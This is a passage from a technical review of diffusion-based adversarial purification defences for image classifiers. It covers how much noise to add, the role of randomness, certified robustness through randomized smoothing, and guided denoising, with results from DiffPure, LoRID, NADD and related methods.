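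A perturbation is much smaller than the difference between two pictures. The rule behind ADP's noise level implies a median distance of about 14 between CIFAR-10 images, while a perturbation at 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. Divergence grows with the square of distance, so at $t^* = 0.1$ it is about 3,300 nats between two typical images and 52 for the perturbation. More noise lowers both figures by the same factor, so there should be a range of noise levels at which the perturbation is hard to detect and the picture is still recognisable. But a classifier also needs the details that separate one class from another, and those may be no larger than the perturbation.

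A third reply is that the theory does not guarantee success on every image. *Purify++* cites results that purified data is close to clean data with high probability "under certain conditions". In *DensePure*, the condition is that the density of real images at the clean image is high enough. This is reasonable, but an attacker can look for images and directions where the condition fails. Liu and colleagues accept that noising narrows the gap between the distributions, but object that experiments had not established how much this contributes to robustness. In their tests, diffusion purifiers lost most of their robustness once the attacker knew the random draws, and the narrower gap does not explain that loss.

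Wang and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with perturbations built to survive purification. They computed these through a different diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, without using DiffPure itself. DiffPure's error rate rose from 6.0% to 63.6%. Both tests used the same amount of noise and the same 4/255 limit on the change to each pixel, so they differed only in the pattern of the perturbation.

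## How much noise to add

A defender using DiffPure must choose the diffusion timestep $t^*$ before knowing what the attacker will do. Too little noise leaves much of the perturbation in place. In the one-value Gaussian example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across clean images, 89% of a perturbation survives at $t^* = 0.05$, 68% at 0.1 and 14% at 0.3. Too much noise removes the information that identifies the image's class.

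### A two-cluster example

Suppose an image is a single number, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and both classes are equally common. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, use the same picture to introduce what they call purification error, where denoising carries an image into the wrong cluster. On the standard schedule, noising the value +1 gives $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$. By Bayes' rule, a perfect reverse process then ends at −1 with probability

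$$P(-1 \mid x_t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(2\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_t/(1-\alpha)\big)}$$

The exponent is $2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ at the typical noisy value, $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}$. The last column of the table is an average over all noise draws, including those that push $x_t$ towards the other cluster.

| $t^*$ | Factor on the image | Noise | Wrong class, typical value | Wrong class, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
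| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | under 0.001% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 2% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 46% | 46% |

At 0.5, the class after purification is almost random. The clusters in this example have no width, so purification removes the perturbation completely whenever it preserves the class. The example therefore shows only the harm from adding noise.

Real images spread the evidence for a class over many colour values. If $n$ values independently indicate the class, the exponent is $n$ times larger, so a feature spread over 100 values is as safe at $t^* = 0.5$ as a single value is at 0.1. Coarse features can survive noise that destroys fine ones, so the right amount of noise depends on what the classifier has to recognise.

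### A bound that cannot choose t*

Nie and colleagues support the case for a small $t^*$ with a bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With probability at least $1-p$,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}-1}\;\,C_p + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma(t^*)$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, and $C_s$ is twice the score's maximum length. For $d$ colour values, $C_p = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d\log(1/p)} + 4\log(1/p)}$.

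The proof splits the reverse process into two parts. One part undoes the shrinking and adds new noise. By itself it would return the clean image plus the whole perturbation and the noise from both stages, which accounts for the first two terms. The other part follows the score, and the proof adds the furthest distance the score could move the image as a further error. In practice the score cancels most of the noise, but the bound counts this correction as additional error.

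The perturbation term never shrinks, and the other two terms grow with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, where the purifier returns the attacked image unchanged. The bound is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise term alone is about 27, while a perturbation at 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5. Liu and Wei measured a distance of about 7 on the same scale for a similar purifier.

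Nie and colleagues combine this bound with their KL theorem to argue that a "sweet spot" exists between too little noise and too much. This is plausible, but the two results can't be used to locate it because neither involves a classifier.

### Choosing t* by experiment

Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under three attacks. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell under every attack, peaking at $t^* = 0.15$ for StAdv, which bends the image, and at 0.075 or 0.1 for the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. In the text, they give 0.075 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.1 for $\ell_2$, but their main experiments use the reverse. They remark that the $\ell_2$ attack disturbs images least, so they probably swapped the two values in the text.

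| Test | Perturbation limit | $t^*$ used |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, three attack types with one setting | 8/255, 1 and 0.05 | 0.125 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 0.15 |
| CelebA-HQ, $\ell_\infty$ | 16/255 | 0.4 and 0.5 |

The $t^*$ values used on CelebA-HQ would be much too high for CIFAR-10. They work on CelebA-HQ because the portraits are larger and the classifier only has to decide whether a person wears glasses or is smiling. Raising $t^*$ from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points on glasses and by 2.2 points on smiles, which depend on subtler detail. Robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT rose by 1.2 and 3.4 points respectively.

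A defender cannot tune $t^*$ this way for an attack that nobody has tried. The setting of 0.125 is a compromise among three known attacks, and a different value might work better against a fourth. The strength of the attack used for tuning also matters. For ADP, tuning against a weak attack favoured far too little noise.

*DiffAttack* repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, which cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%. Moderate diffusion lengths again did best. Long ones lost too much clean accuracy, and short ones, which several DDPM-based purifiers had used, were easier to attack. The paper argues that this is because gradients are easier to compute through a short process. If so, longer processes owe some of their advantage to making gradients harder to compute. But short processes also add less noise, so more of the perturbation survives, as the Gaussian example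 showed. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributes.

### Random levels and repeated passes

The defense can draw $t^*$ at random for each image instead of using a single noise level. Nie and colleagues drew it uniformly from a range around 0.1 and tested this version with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Range of $t^*$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
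| 0.1 exactly | 89.02 | 70.64 ± 0.39 |
| 0.085 to 0.115 | 88.86 | 72.14 ± 1.45 |
| 0.075 to 0.125 | 88.04 | 69.21 ± 2.74 |

The gain of 1.5 points from the narrower range is about as large as its own uncertainty. The wider range lowered both accuracies.

Another approach splits the noise across several short passes, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues did earlier in their guided purifier. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* used eight passes and raised the noise level gradually. In CIFAR-10 results collected by Nguyen and colleagues, this schedule had 55.82% accuracy under PGD+EOT at 8/255, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure, with almost the same clean accuracy. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that the attackers in that test did not know about the schedule, so its advantage against a fully informed attacker remains unclear.

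### Looping the early steps

LoRID, the purifier that Zollicoffer and colleagues propose, takes repetition much further, typically with 10 to 40 passes that each cover only the first 1% to 10% of the schedule. They justify it with a bound on the expected distance from the clean image after $L$ passes of $t/L$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat x_L - x\| \;\le\; L\,\big(M(t/L) + e(t/L)\big) + \|\delta\|$$

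$M$ is the error that the best possible denoiser would make at that noise level, and $e$ is the extra error of the actual network. For standard Gaussian data, $M(t) = 1-\bar\alpha_t$. One pass of 400 steps then contributes about 0.8 to the bound, while ten passes of 40 steps together contribute about 0.2.

This comparison holds the number of network evaluations fixed but not the amount of noise. Early steps add very little noise, so the ten short passes add only about an eighth as much in total (measured by the integral of $\beta$). The theorem mainly shows that adding less noise distorts an image less. Like Nie and colleagues' bound, it does not reduce the perturbation term.

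The Gaussian example gives a better argument for looping. LoRID's main CIFAR-10 setting, 24 passes of 20 steps, adds about as much noise as a single pass to $t^* = 0.115$. That single pass would leave 6% of a perturbation in a direction with standard deviation 0.1, and 62% in one with standard deviation 0.5. The 24 passes leave practically nothing in the first direction and 57% in the second. Looping thus removes nearly all of the perturbation in narrow directions but barely helps in broad ones, where an informed attacker would put it. It also removes the image's own fine detail in the narrow directions.

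On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zollicoffer and colleagues attacked LoRID with AutoAttack, using exact gradients and full knowledge of the loops. LoRID's robust accuracy was 59.14%, compared with 46.88% for DiffPure, but its clean accuracy was 84.20%, about five points below DiffPure's. The DiffPure robust accuracy matches the one in *DiffAttack*, whose attack includes an extra loss term, so DiffPure may have been tested against a stronger attack. With a larger classifier and 20 passes of 25 steps, LoRID's robust accuracy was 66.40%.

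The ImageNet result is harder to trust. LoRID used 30 passes of five steps, which together add about as much noise as one pass to $t^* = 0.04$, far below DiffPure's 0.15. Yet it reported 56.54% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 44.39% for DiffPure. The attack on LoRID used surrogate gradients, which come from an approximation of the purifier with fewer, longer steps. The DiffPure figure comes from a different attack. An exact-gradient attack on the looped purifier would be more convincing.

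LoRID also uses different settings for different attackers, though a deployed system would have to pick one. Against preprocessor-blind attacks on CIFAR-10, it uses five passes of 39 steps and keeps 90.41% clean accuracy, about six points more than with its setting for informed attackers.

For large perturbations, Zollicoffer and colleagues add a Tucker decomposition before the diffusion passes. The decomposition rebuilds the image from a limited number of components, which discards some fine variation. Under a preprocessor-blind attack, it raised robust accuracy from 69.87% to 78.04% at 32/255 but made no useful difference at 8/255.

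### A noise level for each image

A shared $t^*$ may be too high for one image and too low for another. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give examples from CIFAR-10. One attacked image still carries its perturbation after DiffPure's usual 100 steps. A picture of a dog comes out as a frog after 100 steps but as a dog after 60. These examples are suggestive, but DiffPure is random, so a different outcome may depend as much on the noise draw as on the noise level.

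Their method, SSNI, sets the level from the length of the score:

$$t(x) = f\big(\|s_\theta(x, t_S)\|,\; t^*\big)$$

SSNI uses a pretrained network to evaluate an image's score at a fixed reference level $t_S$, and a function $f$ raises or lowers the usual noise level $t^*$ according to the score's norm. Images with smaller norms get less noise. Sun and colleagues attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with PGD+EOT at perturbation limits from 0 to 8/255 and found that the norm increased with the size of the perturbation. They report that adding SSNI to several diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved clean accuracy and robust accuracy under an adaptive white-box attack.

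They also point out that SSNI is more flexible, because a fixed $t^*$ is the special case where $f$ is constant. This helps only if the score leads to the right noise level. An attacker who knows the rule has a reason to look for perturbations that keep the score short, so that the image receives less noise. Yoon and colleagues' joint attacks on ADP had already produced attacked images whose scores were not noticeably longer than normal. SSNI's gains may therefore not hold against an attack that targets this weakness strongly enough.

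### Amplifying the noise and steering back

NADD goes in the opposite direction and adds far more noise than DiffPure. Its diffusion model adds noise without shrinking the image, and on CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16. On DiffPure's schedule this would correspond to a $t^*$ of about 0.74, where hardly any of the image remains. NADD therefore steers the reverse process back to the input. It aims at a target $\bar x$, which is the input plus a random vector of length 0.75 to 1, and mixes a move towards the target with the ordinary denoising step $D$:

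$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + (1-w)\,D + w\,(\bar x - \hat x)$$

Nguyen and colleagues use a method they call ring proximity correction, which aims to place the purified image in a ring around the input, close enough to keep the class but far enough away not to reproduce the attack. The correction stops once the noise level falls to 0.585, and ordinary denoising completes the purification.

The geometry does not support this account well. Even with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation at 8/255 can have a length of 1.74, which can exceed the ring's outer radius. The random vector is also nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so the perturbation remains intact in the target. The accompanying theorem requires an inner radius below about 0.005 for a 38-step process, but the experiments use 0.75.

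The correction also removes most of the noise NADD has just added. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, $w$ stays above 0.85 while the correction is active, so each step covers more than 85% of the remaining distance to the target. Five such steps would reduce noise of 16 to about 0.001. This would explain why raising the forward noise from 0.5 to 32 barely changed clean accuracy.

The stopping point matters much more. When the correction never stopped, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, which is the usual trade-off. The best stopping level again depended on the attack (0.585 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.434 for $\ell_2$), and the main experiments use a separate setting for each.

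Robust accuracy rose with the forward noise up to a level of 16. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, some of the gain comes from making adversarial examples harder to find rather than reducing their number.

The CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 used PGD+EOT with 200 steps, averaging 20 gradients per step and differentiating through the whole purifier. NADD kept 59.52% accuracy, about 13 points more than DiffPure and 4 more than the eight-pass schedule, with clean accuracy near 90% for all three. Its accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack, so PGD+EOT was again the stronger test. On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD's reported accuracy is 44.23%, but only under AutoAttack. NADD needs fewer than 38 purification steps, which makes exact gradients practical to compute. An attacker could use them to look for perturbations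 that survive the final stretch of denoising, after the correction has stopped.

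## Randomness as a source of robustness

DiffPure adds random noise to an image before denoising it and again at every reverse step, so the same image comes out differently each time. It may resist an attack because it removes the adversarial perturbation, in which case the classifier gets the right answer whatever noise is drawn. It may also resist because the perturbation that fools the classifier depends on the noise, and an attacker who can't predict the noise can only use a perturbation that works some of the time.

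Write $\epsilon$ for all the random draws in one run, and let $c(x+\delta,\epsilon)$ be 1 if the system labels the attacked image correctly and 0 if not. An attacker who knows the draws can choose $\delta$ to suit them, while one who doesn't must choose a single $\delta$ in advance. If both attack perfectly, the resulting accuracies satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon \min_\delta c(x+\delta,\epsilon) \;\le\; \min_\delta \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\, c(x+\delta,\epsilon)$$

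The left-hand side measures removal, and the gap between the two sides is what the defender gains by keeping the draws secret. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, so a real attack may miss a perturbation that would work on most draws, which raises the measured accuracy without making the system more robust.

### DiffPure with a deterministic solver

Nie and colleagues tested the role of randomness by replacing DiffPure's reverse process with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which has no random term:

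$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt$$

Nie and colleagues also tested a version of purification that replaces the random reverse process with a deterministic equation, in which the score has half its usual weight. With an exact score, both processes give the same distribution of images at every noise level, although individual images end up in different places. The forward noise stays random in both versions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the deterministic equation raised clean accuracy from 89.02% to 90.79% but cut robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.64% to 39.86%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the deterministic version is easier to attack because it contains much less randomness.

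The ODE also removes less of the perturbation. In the one-value Gaussian example, the random process leaves a fraction $f$ of a perturbation, while the ODE leaves $\sqrt{f}$. At $t^* = 0.1$, the surviving share rises from 8% to 28% where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.1, and from 68% to 83% where it is 0.5. The ODE also preserves more of the image's own detail, which fits the higher clean accuracy. Because the experiment changes both removal and secrecy, the 31-point drop can't be attributed to either alone.

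The size of the drop also depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues compared random and deterministic denoising using exact gradients and PGD+EOT. The random version scored 47.27% and the deterministic one 42.19%, a gap of only five points. With EDM, a newer diffusion design, the gap was two points (62.50% and 60.45%). These networks differ from the one in DiffPure, so comparisons with it are rough. Still, 42.19% is close to Nie and colleagues' deterministic result of 39.86%, while both random results are well below their 70.64%. Much of the original gap may have come from AutoAttack being weak against the random version.

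### When the attacker knows the draws

To separate the effect of removing the perturbation from the effect of keeping the noise secret, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use in the evaluation. They call this the deterministic white-box setting, because the purifier is then a fixed function for the attacker. They built two DiffPure-style purifiers with $t^* = 0.1$, one using DDPM sampling, which adds noise at every reverse step, and the other using DDIM sampling, so that its only noise came from the forward stage. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 PGD steps at 8/255, averaging ten gradients per step when the attacker did not know all of the noise.

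| Draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy of the DDPM purifier (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Forward noise | 45.41 |
| Reverse noise | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

An attacker who knew only the forward noise gained little against the DDPM purifier, because its reverse steps remained unpredictable. The DDIM purifier, which has no reverse noise, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the forward noise. Both purifiers kept a good part of their robustness as long as some of the randomness stayed hidden.

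Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and are poor at removing perturbations. DDPM still scores 16.80%, while the base classifier alone scores zero, so DDPM does remove some of the perturbation. DDIM loses nearly all its accuracy, which also fits the Gaussian calculation, in which deterministic denoising removes less of the perturbation.

These results contradict the claim that forward noise removes the effect of the attack, but not the KL theorem used to support it. The theorem compares distributions of noisy images when the noise is independent of the perturbation. An attacker who knows the noise can choose the perturbation to fit it, which violates that assumption.

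### Steep directions and averaged gradients

Liu and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss around 128 CIFAR-10 images, using a plane containing two perturbations for each image. One came from an attacker who knew the purifier's random draws, and the other from an attacker who averaged over unknown draws. The loss rose steeply towards the first and much more gently towards the second. Adversarial training, by contrast, flattens the loss in every direction that an attacker might try. With the diffusion purifier, the loss still has steep directions, but they depend on the draws, and the average gradient does not point along them.

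Averaging still makes an attack much stronger. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker uses one or ten runs for each gradient.

| Purifier | Clean | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26 | 69.04 | 55.96 |
| Guided purifier of Wang, Lyu and colleagues | 91.80 | 53.13 | 40.97 |
| DDPM version | 85.94 | 60.25 | 47.27 |
| DDIM version | 88.38 | 54.59 | 42.19 |

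All four lose 12 or 13 points. The purifiers did not change, so this part of their apparent robustness came only from noisy gradients. A simple model shows why averaging over ten runs helps so much. Suppose the random part of a single-run gradient is five times as long as the average gradient and is independent between runs. The cosine of the angle between an average over $H$ runs and the true average is then about $1/\sqrt{1+25/H}$, where 1 means perfect alignment. This is 0.20 for one run, 0.53 for ten and 0.89 for a hundred, so each additional run helps the attacker less.

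Liu and colleagues observed the same slowing in practice. As they averaged gradients over more runs, the attack direction moved closer to that of the attacker who knew the random draws, and accuracy fell, but both changes levelled off. Even a precise estimate of the average gradient differs from the best direction for one particular set of draws.

### What secrecy is worth

Real attackers seldom know the random draws. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could work them out by learning the seed of the program's random number generator, but a careful operator can keep the seed secret and change it. The 16.80% figure underestimates the robust accuracy of a system run this way.

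Keeping a purifier's random choices secret can provide lasting protection. For example, a purifier could pick one of ten filters at random for each image, where each filter has a damaging perturbation that the other nine remove. An attacker who knows which filter was picked always succeeds, but without that knowledge they succeed one time in ten, however much computation they use. To test whether diffusion purifiers behave this way, Liu and colleagues restricted the noise to 128 known sets and attacked the average over all of them. The loss rose much less than when the attacker knew the exact set. They take this as evidence that no single perturbation direction works for every draw of the noise.

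But this experiment used only one gradient step, and it measured the loss instead of accuracy. A longer attack might find a perturbation that works on most of the 128 sets even if the average gradient at the starting point does not point directly to it. A run with 200 attack steps and 20 averaged gradients lowered the DDPM purifier's accuracy by a further six points. Protection that depends on noisy gradients shrinks as attackers use more compute, so the accuracy measured under one attack budget may not hold under a larger one.

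Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances. If a perturbed image fools a single run 20% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender can avoid this problem by averaging many runs, as Hill and colleagues did, but the attacker then only has to fool the averaged output.

Liu and colleagues propose adding more randomness to increase the variance of the attack gradients. They gave DiffPure a "corrector", which makes extra random moves during denoising. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 75.78% to 74.22%. The gain may only mean that averaging the attack gradients over ten runs no longer removed enough noise. Attacking the modified purifier with gradients averaged over more runs would help show whether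 it is more robust or whether its gradients are just harder to estimate.

### An intermediate amount of randomness

*Purify++* varies the amount of reverse noise continuously. Its reverse process has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$dx = \Big[h(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\lambda^2)\,g^2(t)\,s_\theta(x,t)\Big]dt + \lambda\, g(t)\,d\bar w$$

where $h$ is the drift of the forward process and $g$ its noise strength. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the deterministic ODE, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is DiffPure's random process. With an exact score, every setting produces the same overall distribution of images. Some randomness is essential somewhere, because running the ODE forwards and then backwards returns the attacked image exactly.

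On the MNIST handwritten digits, robust accuracy was 90.51% at $\lambda = 0$, 93.36% at 0.75 and 92.98% at 1, while clean accuracy stayed close to 99%. The attack was weak, with 40 steps of PGD on the classifier alone and a limit of 0.25 per pixel. The difference between 0.75 and 1 is small, although an intermediate $\lambda$ did best at all five perturbation limits tested.

This attack ignores the purifier, so noisy gradients and secret random draws can't have weakened it. The gain over the ODE must come from how the purifier treats the perturbation. The Gaussian example supports this, since the surviving fraction of the perturbation is $f^{(1+\lambda^2)/2}$, which falls as $\lambda$ rises. More randomness also replaces more of the image's own detail, so an intermediate $\lambda$ can work best. The MNIST test doesn't show which $\lambda$ is best against an attacker who knows the purifier.

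The complete *Purify++* method also uses a more precise solver and EDM, which adds noise without shrinking the image. On CIFAR-10, tuning the randomness raised accuracy under a preprocessor-blind attack from 89.26% to 90.08%. The method scored 83.33% under BPDA+EOT, its strongest gradient-based test, about two points above DiffPure. This doesn't establish how it would perform against exact gradients.

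### When randomness gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns added noise into a mathematical guarantee. Its prediction is the class that wins a vote over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z) = k\big]$$

Suppose the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation shorter than

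$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

in $\ell_2$ length can change the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$.

The proof works because shifting the input by $\delta$ only shifts the bell curve of noisy copies, so the new curve overlaps the old one. An outcome with probability $p$ before the shift must still have probability at least $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$ afterwards. In the example, the winning class's probability cannot fall from 90% to 50% until $\|\delta\|$ reaches 0.32. The bound holds for any classifier $f$ and for attackers with unlimited computing power, provided they choose the perturbation without knowing the noise.

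Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound. The number of copies limits the radius. If the classifier gives all of 100 copies the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 93%, which gives a radius of $1.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the radius rises to $3.8\sigma$.

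Yoon and colleagues applied this method to ADP, whose initial noise supplies the noisy copies. They classified 100 noisy copies of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct label and a large enough radius, was higher than that of Cohen and colleagues' classifier at $\sigma = 0.12$ and comparable at 0.25. They call these results approximate, and 100 copies are indeed too few to rigorously certify a radius above 0.37 at $\sigma = 0.25$. On clean images, ADP's smoothed classifier was more accurate than Cohen and colleagues' at low noise (86% against 75% at $\sigma = 0.25$), but much less accurate at $\sigma = 1$ (27% against 47%).

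### A diffusion model as the denoiser

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, which makes $p_A$ low and the radius small. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as $f$.

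Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a published diffusion model as the denoiser. For a chosen $\sigma$, they find the timestep with the same ratio of noise to image, $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, adjusting for the model's pixel scale of −1 to 1. They add the noise, rescale the image, estimate the clean image in a single network evaluation and classify it. They repeat this 10,000 times per ImageNet image and count the votes. The table gives the percentage of images correctly classified with a certificate at each $\ell_2$ radius.

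| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros appear because 10,000 votes can certify a radius of at most about $3.2\sigma$, not because an attack succeeded. The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier certified result. At radius 3, an earlier method reached 23.4%. These figures are not comparable with DiffPure's ImageNet results, because a perturbation of 4/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of about 6 on images of this size.

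Part of the improvement came from strong classifiers trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, a large vision transformer had 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10 had 55.7%. Fine-tuning the smaller network on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%. Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helped. At a noise level of 0.5, a denoiser trained on the full range gave 72.3% clean accuracy, compared with 60.1% for one trained on that level alone.

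Carlini and colleagues found that denoising in one step worked better than running the whole random reverse process. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process adds sharp details that sometimes belong to another class. They attribute this to the fresh noise added at every step, which destroys information. A deterministic sampler with 18 steps beat one-step denoising at every noise level they tried, which supports their explanation. Reverse noise, which made DiffPure harder to attack, is therefore unnecessary for the certificate and can weaken it by lowering $p_A$.

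*DensePure* keeps the random reverse process but runs it repeatedly and takes a majority vote, which reduces the damage from a single run that adds wrong details. The paper reports an average gain of 7% in certified accuracy over existing methods on ImageNet.

Its theory describes when the most probable clean image has the right class. Suppose the true image $x_0$ has a rival $x_0'$ from another class at distance $d$, and the attacker moves straight towards the rival. The model still prefers $x_0$ as long as the perturbation is shorter than

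$$\frac{d}{2} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{d}\,\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_0')}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level relative to the image. If both images are equally probable, the boundary is halfway between them. If the true image is more probable, the boundary moves towards the rival, and more noise moves it further. If the rival is more probable, noise has the opposite effect. The purified image can also be a different picture of the right class, so the full safe region combines the regions around many images. Nobody knows the true densities, however, so *DensePure* obtains its actual certificates from randomized smoothing.

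### Why DiffPure has no certificate

DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so the smoothing theorem could apply to a version that took a majority vote over many random outputs. But the published defence classifies a single random output and never estimates $p_A$. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that averaging over the noise can smooth the loss, but adding noise alone does not.

A vote over repeated runs would certify only small perturbations. At $t^* = 0.1$, DiffPure's noise corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.17$ for colour values between 0 and 1. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, the certified $\ell_2$ radius would be about 0.65, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes each colour value by up to 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. To certify that length, the probability of an incorrect label on noisy copies would have to be at most about $10^{-24}$, which is far too small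 to verify by sampling.

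## Guiding the denoising to keep the image's content

More forward noise removes more of a perturbation, but it also leaves the reverse process with less of the original picture to rebuild. Guidance tries to ease this conflict by adding a term to each reverse step that steers the result back to the original content. By Bayes' rule, the score of a noisy image $x_t$ given some guide $c$ is

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c) = \nabla\log p(x_t) + \nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

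The diffusion network supplies the first term, and the guide supplies the second. The clean image or its true label would be an ideal guide, but the defender instead has the attacked image, which contains the perturbation, and a classifier that the perturbation may already have fooled.

### Guiding towards the input

GDMP, the guided purifier of Wang, Lyu and colleagues, steers towards the attacked image. An attack changes each colour value only slightly, so a result close to the attacked image is also close to the clean one. GDMP needs the probability that $x_t$ will end up near the attacked image $x_a$, and approximates it as

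$$p(x_a\mid x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-s\,D(x_t,\,x_{a,t})}$$

where $x_{a,t}$ is the attacked image noised to the same level as $x_t$. The distance $D$ is either the mean squared error or the negative of structural similarity (SSIM). An unguided reverse step draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. The guided step keeps the variance and shifts the mean to

$$\mu - s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t, x_{a,t})$$

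With squared error, the shift is a small move straight towards the noised input. If the scale $s$ is too large, the purified image copies the perturbation along with the content. GDMP therefore changes the scale at each step:

$$s_t = \frac{3a}{\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest change the attacker may make to a colour value, and $a$ is a constant chosen by experiment. Apart from $a$, the scale is the ratio of the largest likely noise in a colour value to the largest perturbation left after shrinking. The formula uses 3 because Gaussian draws seldom exceed three standard deviations. When the noise is much larger than the perturbation, imitating the noised input is fairly safe. Near the end of denoising, the perturbation is large relative to the noise, so the scale has to be smaller. For an 8/255 attack, the ratio falls from 8.3 at step 50 to 2.1 at step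 10 and 0.5 at the last step.

The formula requires the defender to assume a value for $\gamma$, although purification is supposed to work without knowledge of the attack. The noise also hides the perturbation less well than the ratio suggests. If every step draws fresh noise for the target, the noise largely cancels over many steps, while the perturbation pulls the image in the same direction each time.

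Wang and colleagues compared three versions, with and without guidance, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacking only the base classifier. Liu and colleagues later attacked the same versions through the purifier with PGD+EOT. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Guide | Preprocessor-blind PGD | Clean, later test | PGD+EOT, 8/255 | PGD+EOT, $\ell_2$ of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74 | 91.41 | 40.82 | 69.63 |
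| Squared error | 90.06 | 91.80 | 40.97 | 70.02 |
| SSIM | 90.10 | 92.19 | 38.18 | 68.95 |

Guidance added 1.4 points against the attack that didn't account for the purifier and almost nothing against the attack that did. The later test used 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for accuracies near 40%, so even the lower SSIM figure may be due to chance. Sun and colleagues tested GDMP without guidance because *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* had found that version to be the most robust.

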